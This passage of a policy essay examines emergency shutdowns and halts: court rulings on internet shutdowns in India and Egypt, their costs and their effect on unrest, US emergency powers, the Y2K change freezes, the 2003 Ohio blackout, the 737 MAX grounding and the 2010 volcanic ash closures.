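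The same court, the ECOWAS Court of Justice, has since ruled that Senegal's internet shutdowns in June and July 2023 violated the right to work as well as freedom of expression, according to its *ECOWAS Court Finds Senegal in Violation of Freedom of Expression*.

### India's test of proportion

India's Supreme Court dealt with the merits in more detail than the judge in Zimbabwe did, but gave the petitioners less immediate help. On 4 August 2019 the authorities cut off mobile phones, landlines and the internet in the Kashmir valley. The next day the central government removed Jammu and Kashmir's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, and Ghulam Nabi Azad, an opposition politician, asked the court to restore communications.

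At first the government declined to give them its orders, claiming privilege. It eventually gave the court eight, four by senior police officers and four by an official confirming those. It also said that it could not block only social media. Azad's lawyer pointed out that authorities in the same state had done so in 2017.

The court ruled in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), five months after the shutdown began. It held that the constitution protects speech and trade carried on over the internet, so a suspension must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must first look for a less intrusive measure. It also held that:

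- no order may suspend the internet indefinitely;
- the authorities must publish every order so that people can challenge it;
- a committee must review each suspension every seven working days.

But the judges did not order the internet restored in Kashmir. They said the state had not fully informed them of conditions there and that danger might remain, so they told the authorities to review their own orders against the new test. *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases* (2020), by the lawyers Mukhopadhyay and Gupta, criticises the court for giving no immediate relief to 12.5 million people. Within the week, officials let mobile users in parts of Jammu reach bank and government websites, but CPJ, a press freedom group, notes that the districts of Kashmir itself did not yet have even this limited access.

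A second group of petitioners then asked for faster mobile service, because the authorities had restored only 2G, which is too slow for most modern websites. In May 2020 the Supreme Court passed their request to a committee of senior civil servants. Full-speed mobile internet returned in February 2021, 18 months after the cut.

Elsewhere in India, the ruling changed the rules more than the practice. Maheshwari and Daka (2024), in *Curtains over Connectivity*, counted 428 shutdowns between 2020 and 2024, and most of the state governments responsible still did not publish their orders. The Internet Society's tracker lists a 44-day mobile shutdown in one district of Assam in autumn 2025, nearly three times the 15-day limit on a single order.

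### Egypt's fines and their reversal

Egypt is a rare case in which a court held officials personally liable for an internet shutdown. In May 2011, three months after President Hosni Mubarak fell, an administrative court fined him 200 million Egyptian pounds, his interior minister 300 million and his prime minister 40 million. DW's *Legally accountable* (2011) put the total at $90 million. The court rejected the security defence, saying that the cut had aimed at "protecting the regime and its head", as quoted in Masaar's *Fining the president, prime minister, and minister of interior*.

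The officials appealed. A body that advises the courts recommended annulling the judgment because the plaintiffs had not proved any damage. In March 2018 the Supreme Administrative Court annulled it, finding that the shutdown had served the public interest and state security. According to Egypt Independent, the court relied on an earlier criminal judgment and on witness testimony in that case about conditions during the blackout. No further appeal was possible.

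Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same five days. The first ruled while the revolution's supporters were gaining power, and the second ruled under Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, a former general. The timing does not prove that politics decided either case. But an official weighing a future shutdown order would learn more from who was likely to govern afterwards than from either judgment.

### Putting a price on a shutdown

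Cost estimates have become a standard argument against shutdowns. Most follow a method that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published in 2016 and applied to 81 shutdowns. NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* builds on it and lets anyone produce what NetBlocks itself calls "rough estimates". In its simplest form, the calculation is

cost = daily output × share that depends on the internet × days × share of the country cut off

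Egypt's economy produced about $219 billion in 2010, or $600 million a day. If 3 per cent of that depended on the services the government cut off in 2011, each day of the shutdown cost $18 million and five days cost $90 million. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the same two figures at the time, but warned that they covered only lost telecommunications and internet revenue and left out call centres, tourism and online trade. If the share were 15 per cent, the five days would have cost $450 million.

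That share is the least reliable number in the calculation. Statistics on the digital economy mostly measure companies that sell digital services, so the estimate understates losses to other businesses, such as a wholesaler who takes orders by WhatsApp. But it also overstates losses by counting some sales that are only postponed, such as when a customer who could not order on Tuesday orders on Friday.

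The formula also attributes all lost internet business to the shutdown, including losses that unrest would have caused by itself. Governments tend to cut off the internet during unrest, when shops close and people stay at home anyway. Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024), working for the Internet Society, warn that broad estimates based on national output may mislead for reasons like these. They instead use statistical models that draw on data about protests, elections and local economies to separate the effect of the shutdown from its circumstances. The resulting calculator put the cost of Pakistan's four-day shutdown in May 2023 at more than $17 million, according to CircleID's *Quantifying Internet Shutdowns* (2023). However, shutdowns make events harder to record, and the models can adjust only for recorded events.

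Top10VPN's latest annual estimate of the cost of internet shutdowns, made with NetBlocks' tool, is $19.7 billion for 2025, up from $7.69 billion in 2024. It covers 212 shutdowns in 28 countries. Russia accounts for $11.9 billion, leaving about $7.8 billion for the other countries, slightly more than the worldwide total for 2024. Of Russia's share, $3.73 billion comes from an unusual restriction that let only about the first 16 kilobytes of many Western websites load. Top10VPN treated it as a complete outage of those sites and calls the figure a "high-level approximation".

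In January 2026, the Internet Society's own *Internet Shutdowns* page estimated that shutdowns had cost $83 million over the previous 12 months, about 1/240 of Top10VPN's figure for nearly the same period. The page listed shutdowns in only 14 countries and used a different method, but the gap is still too large to treat either total as a measurement. Top10VPN also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it reviews VPNs.

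### Whether shutdowns reduce unrest

A government could accept all of these costs and still argue that the shutdown prevented something worse. In the cost test, that claim depends on *e*, the share of the harm that the stop averts. Researchers have found little evidence that *e* is large.

In *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014), Navid Hassanpour studied Egypt using a model in which people join a protest once enough of those around them have joined. Better communication can keep people at home in this model, because it shows them how many others are staying there. Hassanpour compared the spread of protests across Cairo before and after the government's shutdown on 28 January 2011, and found that they broke out in more places afterward. He argued that the shutdown alerted people who had ignored the protests, sent others outside to find out what was happening, and replaced one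 large gathering with many that the police could not contain.

The model is plausible, but the Egyptian evidence for it is thin. It comes from a single shutdown, and organisers had already planned marches for that day from mosques all over the city. The protests would probably have spread even if the phones had worked.

Jan Rydzak's study of India, *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), covered far more cases (a bandh is a general strike). Rydzak tracked thousands of protests day by day across the Indian states in 2016 and compared those under a shutdown with those where the internet stayed on. Violence rose more with each successive day under a shutdown than it did otherwise. The effect on peaceful protest was unclear. Rydzak's explanation is that a riot takes very little coordination compared with a peaceful march.

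However, officials may cut off the internet where they expect violence to get worse, in which case the shutdown would coincide with rising violence without causing it. Rydzak's comparison cannot fully rule this out, but it does count against the claim that shutdowns reliably calm unrest, since a strong calming effect should have been visible in so many protests.

Nepal's social media block in September 2025 is a clearer case of a restriction that made matters worse. The government blocked 26 platforms that had not met new registration rules, and the block set off mass protests in which more than 75 people died. The government lifted the block after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards.

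Some governments may shut down the internet to help their forces or hide abuses, rather than to restore calm. Anita Gohdes, in *Pulling the Plug* (2015), compared killings in the Syrian civil war on days with and without a national internet outage. The Syrian government's forces killed significantly more people during outages, especially where they were fighting armed opponents. Because an outage can also hide deaths, Gohdes estimated how many had gone unrecorded. The pattern suggests that the government timed its cuts to support military operations. Access Now counted 70 shutdowns in 2025 that coincided with killings, torture or other grave abuses. A shutdown that helps soldiers attack or keeps a massacre out of the news has achieved its purpose, and the cost test should count that as a further harm.

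### The power that the United States never settled

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 may allow American presidents to shut down parts of the internet. It lets them close radio stations in a war, a disaster or another national emergency. In January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress added a similar power over "wire communication", which applies only in a war or under the threat of one. Internet cables could well count as wires and mobile networks as radio. No president has tried to use the section against the internet, so no court has ruled on whether it applies.

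In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed a more specific power. Their bill would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order the owners of the most critical networks to take protective measures for 30 days at a time. A committee amendment would have required Congress to approve anything beyond 120 days. The sponsors argued that the bill was narrower than section 706 because any measure had to be the least disruptive one feasible.

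Opponents called the bill an "internet kill switch", and the name stuck. The sponsors of a later bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, used the phrase themselves. Lieberman weakened his case by telling a television interviewer that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that America needed to be able to as well. The bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. In February 2011, weeks after Egypt went offline, the sponsors tried again with a version stating that no official could shut down the internet, but it also failed. In 2020 a bipartisan group of legislators proposed removing the president's power over the internet from section 706, and Congress did not pass that either.

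A bill that limits an emergency power has to describe it, which alarms people who did not know the power existed. The old law alarms few people because few have read it. Lieberman's opponents therefore defeated a bill that would have limited the power and left the vaguer old law in force.

After the London bombings of July 2005, authorities in New York cut off mobile service in several road tunnels in case someone used a phone to set off a bomb. In 2006, federal officials established a procedure for mobile shutdowns, called Standard Operating Procedure 303. State or federal security officials send a request to a national coordinating centre, which checks that the request is genuine, asks questions about whether the shutdown is necessary and passes the instruction to the phone companies. A similar process restores service.

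The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued for the text. A district court ordered its release in 2013, but an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the government could withhold material whose publication might endanger lives, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016. The heavily redacted public version shows roughly who may request a shutdown, but not what questions the centre asks or which answers it accepts.

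The best-known American shutdown did not use this procedure. On 11 August 2011, the Bay Area Rapid Transit agency, BART, expected a protest in its San Francisco stations over a fatal shooting by one of its police officers. BART controlled the underground equipment that carried phone signals, so it switched off service in the downtown stations for about three hours without needing the phone companies' agreement. The protest did not take place. The following Monday, a crowd came to protest against the phone shutdown, and BART temporarily closed all four downtown stations.

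In December 2011 BART adopted a policy that allowed future service cuts only in response to extraordinary threats. The Federal Communications Commission asked for public comment in 2012 but issued no rule. A 2013 California law generally requires a government agency to get a judge's order before interrupting phone service, except in extreme emergencies.

### Feasible without being legitimate

A shutdown order is legitimate if the people subject to it have good reason to accept it, and an order can be politically feasible without being legitimate. People might accept a shutdown that has a basis in law, comes with a reason they can check, goes no further than necessary and leaves them somewhere to complain. Uganda's internet blackout during the January 2026 election was clearly feasible, but it did not require voters to agree.

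Internet shutdowns, unlike power cuts, take away the means of objecting to them. Bhasin could not publish the Srinagar edition of her newspaper between 6 August and 11 October 2019. She argued that the restrictions had stifled the press. The Supreme Court replied that she had brought no evidence that other newspapers in the area were unable to publish, and the government said that some had kept going. Such evidence would have been difficult to gather in a valley without phones. In Egypt, the advisory body similarly said that the plaintiffs had not shown their losses.

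A lack of protest after an internet shutdown is weak evidence of consent. Some of the people affected may agree with the order, but others cannot reach a lawyer, a journalist or one another, or are afraid of the police. By contrast, Texans who lost their heating could complain to reporters and legislators as soon as their phones had power, and the state's top grid officials left their posts within weeks. BART's passengers lost phone service for three hours in a handful of stations, and could complain once they went above ground.

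## How computer systems were frozen for the year 2000

In the autumn of 1999, banks, government agencies and companies stopped changing many of their computer systems but kept them running. These change freezes protected repairs to a date fault that might otherwise cause failures on 1 January 2000. People already using a system lose nothing in a freeze, much as a pause in AI training leaves existing models in service. The freezes therefore met far less resistance than a power cut or an internet shutdown, except from people waiting for a change.

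### The date fault and the risk of late changes

Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year and assumed the first two were 19, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In 1999, a pension program could subtract 35 from 99 to work out that someone born in 1935 was 64. A year later, it would subtract 35 from 0 and get minus 35. People called the fault Y2K, short for "year 2000".

Programmers had to find such calculations, correct them and test the whole system again. Michigan's state government had a team of 200 working on this from 1997. Dan Lohrmann, then its chief information officer, says in IT Brew's *Why nothing happened during Y2K* (2025) that old code in COBOL, a business programming language, was probably 90 per cent of the problem.

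Once a repaired system had passed its tests, any further change could bring the fault back or introduce a new one. The Federal Reserve's *Procedures to Manage the Risks Posed by Changes to Information Systems* (1998) explains that the later a change was made, the riskier it was, because less time was left to test the system and watch it in use. If the Federal Reserve changed a system that exchanged data with commercial banks, those banks might have to retest their own systems.

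Some late changes went wrong. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, records that a Y2K software update at the phone company Ameritech filled the government pages of Milwaukee's phone book with errors. A Florida county sent out incorrect water bills after a similar repair. On 30 January 2000, a system upgrade disrupted the emergency phone service in Minneapolis for several hours.

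The Federal Reserve tightened its rules in stages:

| Period | Changes it allowed |
|---|---|
| January–March 1999 | All |
| April–June 1999 | All but discretionary changes, which should wait until spring 2000 |
| July–September 1999 | Changes to existing systems; new systems only after a joint review |
| October 1999–March 2000 | Emergency fixes, routine maintenance, and approved changes critical to the business |
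| 19 December–15 January | As above, but emergency fixes and routine maintenance also needed approval |

The exceptions were necessary because testing had not caught every fault. One specialist quoted in CIO's *Deep Freeze* expected 55 per cent of Y2K failures to occur during 2000, so an organisation that banned all changes could not have repaired them.

### Who ordered the freezes

Nobody ordered a national freeze. Each organisation froze what it already controlled, and most needed no new law to do so.

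The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, froze part of its own rulemaking. In its *Policy Statement on Regulatory Moratorium to Facilitate the Year 2000 Conversion*, dated 27 August 1998, the SEC promised that no new rule requiring major reprogramming would take effect between 1 June 1999 and 31 March 2000. It kept the right to make exceptions in an emergency and left stock exchanges free to change their own rules. Because this was only a statement of policy, the SEC did not have to consult the public first, and nobody could sue it for breaking the promise.

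The Federal Reserve urged Congress and the other banking agencies to limit changes that required reprogramming, according to American Banker's *Fed Urges Year 2000 Regulatory Slowdown*. In May 1999, the White House budget director asked federal agencies to consider postponing new regulations and to allow changes to their own systems only "where absolutely necessary" (Lew, 1999, *Minimizing Regulatory and Information Technology Requirements*). On 19 November, the banking supervisors' joint council, the FFIEC, gave banks similar advice in *Information Security Precautions During the Century Rollover Period* (1999), warning that hackers might strike when banks would struggle to tell an attack from a date fault.

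Each company decided for itself whether to freeze its systems. The British bank NatWest planned to freeze its systems from October 1999 to February 2000, according to *After the Fix* (1999), a news report from that March. Several trading firms stopped new development from 30 September. In a survey reported in Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999), 36 per cent of IT organisations had begun a freeze or planned one for the rest of the year. Others froze only their most important systems, or finished repairs early and carried on with new projects.

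The freeze at Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, was more contentious because Congress had already set dates for some of the changes. A 1997 law required a new way of paying hospitals for outpatient care from 1 January 1999. In July 1998 Nancy-Ann Min DeParle, who ran the agency in charge of Medicare, told a House subcommittee that this change would have to wait, along with new payment systems for home health care and ambulances. In testimony quoted in Hospital Home Health's *Min DeParle minces no words*, she said that 49 million lines of code needed repair and that Medicare handled nearly a billion claims a year.

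The outpatient system took effect on 1 August 2000, 19 months late, according to the Federal Register's *Medicare Program; Prospective Payment System for Hospital Outpatient Services* (2000). Home care agencies remained on an interim payment system. *What could be worse than the interim payment system?*, a trade article, describes many of them struggling to survive it. Medicare's managers also planned to hold back increases in doctors' fees, possibly until April 2000. After doctors objected, the managers said they would make the updates in October and mid-January if the repairs stayed on schedule. It is unclear whether the objections or the progress on repairs mattered more.

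### Stopping trains at midnight

Some operators briefly stopped their machines at midnight on New Year's Eve. The Dallas transit agency, DART, held its trains at stations near a tunnel and a bridge from 11:55 p.m. until 12:10 a.m., then resumed normal service (DART 2000).

Many other organizations announced similar plans. The Los Angeles Times' *Companies and Consumers Y2K Ready--or Not* reported that Amtrak, the national passenger railway, would hold its 49 running trains in stations for between a few minutes and two hours, and that freight railroads would also pause. The Chicago Transit Authority planned to keep its trains in stations for five to ten minutes on either side of midnight (CTA, 1999). US Steel planned to stop producing steel for several hours, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked staff and students to turn off 20,000 computers until 2 January, according to CBS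 News' *Brief Lull Will Announce 2000*. France's national railway planned a 20-minute stop, partly to "respond to the anxiety" of passengers.

Companies that trusted their repairs still paused, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose each Amtrak train carried 200 passengers and the stop delayed each of them by an hour, valued at $20. The total would be about $200,000. If the stop was sure to prevent a crash that would do $100 million of damage, it was worthwhile as long as the chance of that crash without it was above 1 in 500. Most of the passengers had also chosen to travel on a night when they knew the train might stop.

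(Airlines cut their schedules by 15 to 35 per cent over the same two days, but only because few people had bought tickets.)

A less benign disconnection came in the last days of 1999, when Nigeria's state-run telephone company cut off private carriers, saying their systems were not ready for 2000. Thousands of customers lost service. The company may have been right about the systems, but it was deciding whether other companies in its industry could operate.

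### Coordination without a commander

President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998 and chose John Koskinen, a former deputy director of the White House budget office, to chair it. Koskinen oversaw federal agencies' repairs and could speak for the government, but he had no general power to give orders to banks, power companies or phone companies. The Council instead set up more than 25 working groups, each led by one or more federal bodies, and worked with over 250 outside organisations, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

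Regulators could be much firmer in industries they already supervised. Banking supervisors wanted banks to finish testing their most important systems by 30 June 1999. SEC commissioner Laura Unger said securities firms would have to certify their readiness by 31 August, and that the SEC could shut down those that were not ready after 15 October, according to American Banker's *SEC Official Discusses Y2K-Related Measures*.

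The Senate committee thought there was too little time for top-down regulation of other industries. Companies had to learn from one another instead, but at first many were afraid to share what they knew. A company that told customers its product was safe might be sued if the product failed, and competitors worried that sharing information might violate antitrust law.

Congress dealt with these fears in two laws. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited companies' liability for Y2K statements they made in good faith and gave them some protection from antitrust claims. GAO reports that several big phone companies then offered to share information with smaller ones, and leaders of the electricity industry held regional conferences to discuss faults and tests. The Y2K Act of July 1999 was meant to discourage frivolous lawsuits. It generally required people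 to notify a company before suing, and gave the company 30 days to respond and 60 more to fix the problem if it offered to.

The first law probably did more good, because it came early enough for companies to use what they learned. The second came less than six months before the deadline and made some harmed customers wait longer to sue. A company needs no permission to leave its own software unchanged, so neither law was needed for a freeze.

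Companies also put pressure on one another. Banks depended on phone companies, which depended on power companies, so each industry checked whether the others were ready. Once they began publishing their findings, nobody wanted to be the last to finish. A House subcommittee graded federal agencies on their progress. The share of critical systems that were ready at the main agencies rose from 21 per cent in May 1997 to 99.9 per cent in December 1999.

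Over the new year, the Council ran a monitoring centre with roughly 175 to 200 staff, which collected reports from each industry. The centre had no mandate to make decisions, but many senior officials were present in case decisions were needed. The Council closed at the end of March 2000 (Nextgov, *President's Y2K council disbands*, 2000).

### Why so few people objected

The freezes were tied to a date that no one could dispute. The SEC gave nine months' notice of its moratorium and the Federal Reserve almost a year's notice of its freeze, so companies could finish urgent work beforehand. Both institutions set 31 March 2000 as the end date. Without one, every department would have had a reason to press for an exception. The Federal Reserve also planned to consider ending its freeze early. It expected a backlog of postponed projects and intended to decide in advance which would go first.

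Competition was less of an obstacle to the freeze because the SEC's promise covered every firm it regulated, and a bank that postponed a new service for six months lost little if its rivals did the same. This protected firms only partly, because many companies did not freeze their systems, and some kept investing in online shopping while competitors waited.

Most importantly, people could still withdraw money and make phone calls. The losses fell mainly on those who sold new systems or were waiting for new rules. IBM's revenue in the last quarter of 1999 fell 4 per cent from a year earlier, or about $1 billion, to $24.2 billion, and the company blamed its customers' freezes. The freezes explain only part of that fall, since sales in one of IBM's main computer lines had been falling for five quarters, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *IBM Bids Goodbye, Good Riddance to Y2K* (2000).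 Some of IBM's lost sales would also have come back when the freezes ended. Nobody seems to have calculated the total cost of the freezes.

### What the repairs cost

The repairs themselves were far more expensive. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, or roughly $360 per person. The federal government's share was about $8.5 billion. The consultancy Gartner estimated American spending at $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion, from the research firm IDC, to $500 billion, from a Newsweek journalist.

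These figures are rough. Many organisations assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code, and some of the money bought new computers they would have needed within a few years anyway.

### Was the effort needed?

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Sceptics took this as proof that the danger had been exaggerated, while people who had done the repairs credited their own work. According to Wikipedia's *Year 2000 problem*, Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, later said that he had sent hundreds of press releases about research suggesting the problem was smaller than people feared, and that the media had largely ignored them.

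The sceptics' best evidence comes from abroad. Most analysts agreed that Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person than the United States, yet all three avoided the serious disruption that many had predicted. If the American repairs had been essential, countries that did less should have suffered more.

The Senate committee offered several explanations. These countries relied less on computers, and those that started late could copy methods and tools that Americans had paid to develop. Many organisations abroad also turned their computers' clocks back as a temporary fix, or switched to manual operation over the new year. Repairs also speeded up. Koskinen recalled that perhaps half the delegates at the first United Nations meeting on Y2K, in December 1998, were not sure why they were there. Six months later, nearly all the countries at the second meeting had a serious national programme.

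So the comparison suggests that a country with fewer computers could start late, repair the most important systems and have people ready to deal with the rest, but it does not show what would have happened if nobody had acted. The United States could probably have done somewhat less, although if every country had waited, there would have been no tested methods to copy.

The faults that did occur show what unrepaired software could do. By mid-February, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from health care providers who had not upgraded their systems. Shops that had not installed a free update charged some customers' credit cards twice. Seven of the Navajo Nation police's eight dispatch servers failed, and officers worked manually until 19 January. The US Defense Department could not process data from one of its intelligence satellite systems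 and did not fully restore it until 3 January.

These problems were all manageable, which supports the sceptics, but most occurred in systems that people could work around. Few large banks had left their main systems unrepaired, so no one saw what would have happened if several had failed at once. Official reports also missed some faults. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, even though reliable news services had reported many in countries such as Britain, Germany and Australia.

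The case for the effort is weakest for embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and pumps. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail, but tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent. In a lecture, however, the software engineer Martyn Thomas said that 50 to 80 per cent of the more sophisticated embedded systems failed Y2K tests (Thomas, 2017). The figures may differ partly because a system contains many chips, and because a system that showed the wrong date could fail a test and still do its job. Either way, engineers spent a lot of money checking equipment that would have kept working, though they could not have known this without testing it.

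The repairs as a whole are easy to defend on cost. If widespread failures would have cost $1 trillion, about a tenth of American output in 1999, and repairs costing $100 billion would have prevented them, the repairs were worth making if the chance of those failures was above 10 per cent. Given how many programs contained the fault, they seem a reasonable bet. But this calculation considers all the repairs together, and the first $50 billion, spent on payment systems and other essential software, probably prevented much more harm than the second $50 billion.

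Few people had any reason to find out how much preparation was enough. The Senate committee concluded that the spending was necessary, but the committee had spent two years urging people to prepare. Stuart Umpleby, a management professor who studied the repairs, says a British manager privately expected Y2K to have only small effects but hid this from his worried superiors because he needed their support to get the work done.

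## Shutdowns that were missed, ordered late or lifted under pressure

The organisations that froze their computers for the year 2000 chose their own dates and mostly kept to them. Officials had more trouble in four emergencies. In 2003, grid operators in Ohio never ordered a power cut that could have contained a huge blackout. In 2019, the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after much of the world had already done so. In 2010, European authorities imposed a strict ban on flying through volcanic ash and gave it up within six days. That same year, an American court blocked a ban on deepwater drilling less than four weeks after it began.

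### Ohio, August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began on the lines of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three of its main transmission lines touched trees and disconnected. Their power moved onto smaller lines, which overloaded and began to fail. At 4:05:57 another main line disconnected, and within minutes the failure had spread across eight states and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power, some of them for four days.

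The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05:57 p.m. could have averted the wider blackout. That was about 2.4 per cent of the 61,800 MW eventually lost. A four-hour cut would have withheld 6,000 MWh, worth $54 million at $9,000 per MWh or $210 million at $35,000. Estimates of the blackout's cost to the United States start at $4 billion, so the cut would have been worth making if the chance of a blackout was above roughly 1 to 5 per cent.

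FirstEnergy's operators did not need anyone's permission to disconnect customers, and their written procedures for overloaded lines included doing so. But they did not know they were in an emergency. The software that raised alarms in their control room had failed at 2:14 p.m., and for almost an hour and a half they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. When a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had disconnected, FirstEnergy's operator replied that he saw no problem because he had seen no alarms. A nuclear plant on the company's system called three times, and on the second call, at 3:42, the plant's operator said, "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive."

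MISO, which coordinated the region's grid, could not make up for this. One of its engineers had turned off the automatic updates of its computer model to correct an error, then gone to lunch without turning them back on. The task force also found that MISO lacked the authority and the tools to act in FirstEnergy's place.

At about 3:45, FirstEnergy's shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. That left 20 minutes, and the operators still did not cut off any customers. They might not have been able to cut 1,500 MW in that time. The company could switch off few of its lines remotely, and its plan for larger cuts involved sending staff out to switch lines off by hand. It had written the plan for a shortage of electricity, which usually develops slowly enough for crews to get into position. Its operators had never trained for an emergency on a simulator.

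The task force nevertheless worried that operators who do recognise an emergency might hesitate to cut power for fear of being sued or punished, though it did not find that this fear had held anyone back in Ohio. It recommended that legislators and regulators shield from lawsuits anyone who cuts power under approved guidelines, and say publicly that such a cut is not a sign of failure.

The recommendation still makes sense, because an operator who had blacked out part of Cleveland on a hot working afternoon could never have proved that the cut saved New York. Lawmakers and courts can deal with lawsuits, as the Texas Supreme Court did when it ruled ERCOT immune. Protecting operators' careers is harder, because an employer or a governor can always find another reason to fire them.

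### The Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led an automated system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. The European Union's regulator and several others followed on 12 March. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, the last of the world's main aviation regulators to do so, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law allocates the power to halt dangerous systems.

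A federal statute lets the head of the FAA issue an emergency order that takes effect at once, so the agency's authority was never in doubt. It delayed because it did not think it had the evidence to justify a grounding. On 11 March it told other regulators that it had no data to draw conclusions from. On the evening of 12 March its acting head, Dan Elwell, said that its review had found no basis for a grounding and that no foreign authority had supplied data that would justify one.

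The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says that the next morning Boeing asked for an urgent call with Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, and showed him that the two aircraft had followed similar flight paths. Investigators at the crash site had also found a part showing that the Ethiopian aircraft's wing flaps were up, and MCAS operates only when they are. Bahrami walked to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet." ATW's *FAA grounds MAXs, cites new data and physical evidence* reports that Canada had already acted that day on the same satellite data, and Boeing itself recommended suspending flights worldwide.

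Even then, the FAA did not have proof. Its emergency order (FAA, 2019) cited only "the possibility of a shared cause". The agencies that acted earlier had wanted a reason to believe that the aircraft was safe after two crashes in less than five months, whereas the FAA wanted a reason to believe that it was unsafe.

Engineers in the FAA's own Seattle office recommended grounding the Boeing 737 MAX because the crashes looked alike, the Transportation Department's inspector general found (The Independent, 2023). A preliminary analysis put the chance of another accident within 60 days at 25 per cent if nothing changed. Managers never reviewed it because the engineers did not have detailed flight data. In the managers' favour, the inspector general also noted that officials were receiving information about the aircraft's configuration which suggested that MCAS might not be to blame (quoted by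 AVweb). The inspector general concluded that waiting for data was normal practice at the FAA, but outdated (CNN, 2023).

If the 25 per cent estimate covered the whole fleet and the risk was the same every day, the chance of a crash was about 0.5 per cent a day. American airlines flew 74 of the 387 aircraft, so the chance that one of theirs would crash was about 0.1 per cent a day. If a crash would have cost $2 billion, each day of delay in grounding them cost about $2 million on average. That is a modest price for better evidence due the next day, but the FAA did not know when the evidence would arrive and had set no deadline for deciding without it.

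The more harmful delay was the four months between the crashes. In February 2019, Bahrami described the Lion Air accident to members of Congress as a "one off" and blamed the pilots. Boeing had known since 2012 that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". It had not told the FAA, and a regulator that insists on data depends on the company it regulates to supply it.

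The grounding lasted 20 months, and the FAA (2021) repeatedly refused to predict when it would end, saying that it was following "a thorough process, not a prescribed timeline". It did spell out what had to happen first:

- Boeing had to change the flight control software and make other design changes that the FAA specified.
- Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union jointly evaluated the new pilot training.
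- Each American airline needed the FAA's approval for its own training programme.
- The FAA inspected every aircraft built since the grounding individually, instead of leaving this to Boeing.

The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, though each aircraft stayed on the ground until its airline had completed the required work. Other countries made their own decisions. The review had also found faults unrelated to the crashes, including wires that ran too close together in about a dozen places.

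The 737 MAX grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*. Boeing had a strong reason to fight the grounding, yet it stayed in force. The company needed passengers to trust the aircraft again, and only regulators could restore that trust. Airlines also lost money, but most could keep flying other models.

### Volcanic ash over Europe, April 2010

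Volcanic ash can melt inside a jet engine and choke it. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet lost all four engines in an ash cloud near Indonesia before its crew restarted them. International guidance therefore called for pilots to avoid ash at any concentration. For decades this caused little disruption, because most eruptions happened where planes had room to fly around them.

On 14 April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began sending ash towards some of the busiest airspace in the world. The air traffic control company NATS stopped serving flights in contaminated airspace from noon the next day, according to *A history of ash and aviation* by the CAA, the British regulator. Other countries did the same as the cloud spread. FlightGlobal reported that more than 20 countries closed airspace, shutting some 300 airports, and that traffic on 17 and 18 April, the peak of the disruption,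 was 79 per cent below its normal level of about 28,000 flights a day.

The zero-ash rule made it easy to close the airspace, because officials only had to establish that ash was present. It also made reopening very difficult. The volcano kept erupting and the weather kept the ash over Britain, so as long as the rule barred flying in any ash, nobody could say when flights would resume.

*The European air traffic management response to volcanic ash crises* reports more than 100,000 cancelled flights, 10 million people affected and over $1.8 billion in airline losses. Weaker carriers risked collapse, according to AVweb's *Icelandic Volcano’s Ash Cloud Impact, By The Numbers*. A spokesman for IATA, the airlines' trade association, complained in Wings' *The volcanic disruption* that Europe's transport ministers had taken five days to meet. Each country controlled its own airspace, so no single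 authority could reopen airspace across Europe.

Airlines also ran test flights over the weekend of 17 and 18 April, which were good publicity but proved very little about safety. If ash would have brought down one flight in 10,000, forty test flights would still all have landed safely 99.6 per cent of the time, but a normal day's traffic would have suffered about three crashes. Research aircraft gave much better evidence by measuring the concentration of ash, though the measurements were useful only if someone could say what concentration was dangerous.

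Only the engine manufacturers could say how much ash an engine could safely tolerate, and at first they would not agree on a figure. They had little reason to hurry, because a manufacturer that approved flying through ash would share the blame for any crash, while airlines bore most of the cost of staying on the ground. The CAA held daily conference calls with almost 100 organisations. On 19 April ministers agreed to divide the airspace into three bands by ash concentration, but the manufacturers still had not settled on a limit.

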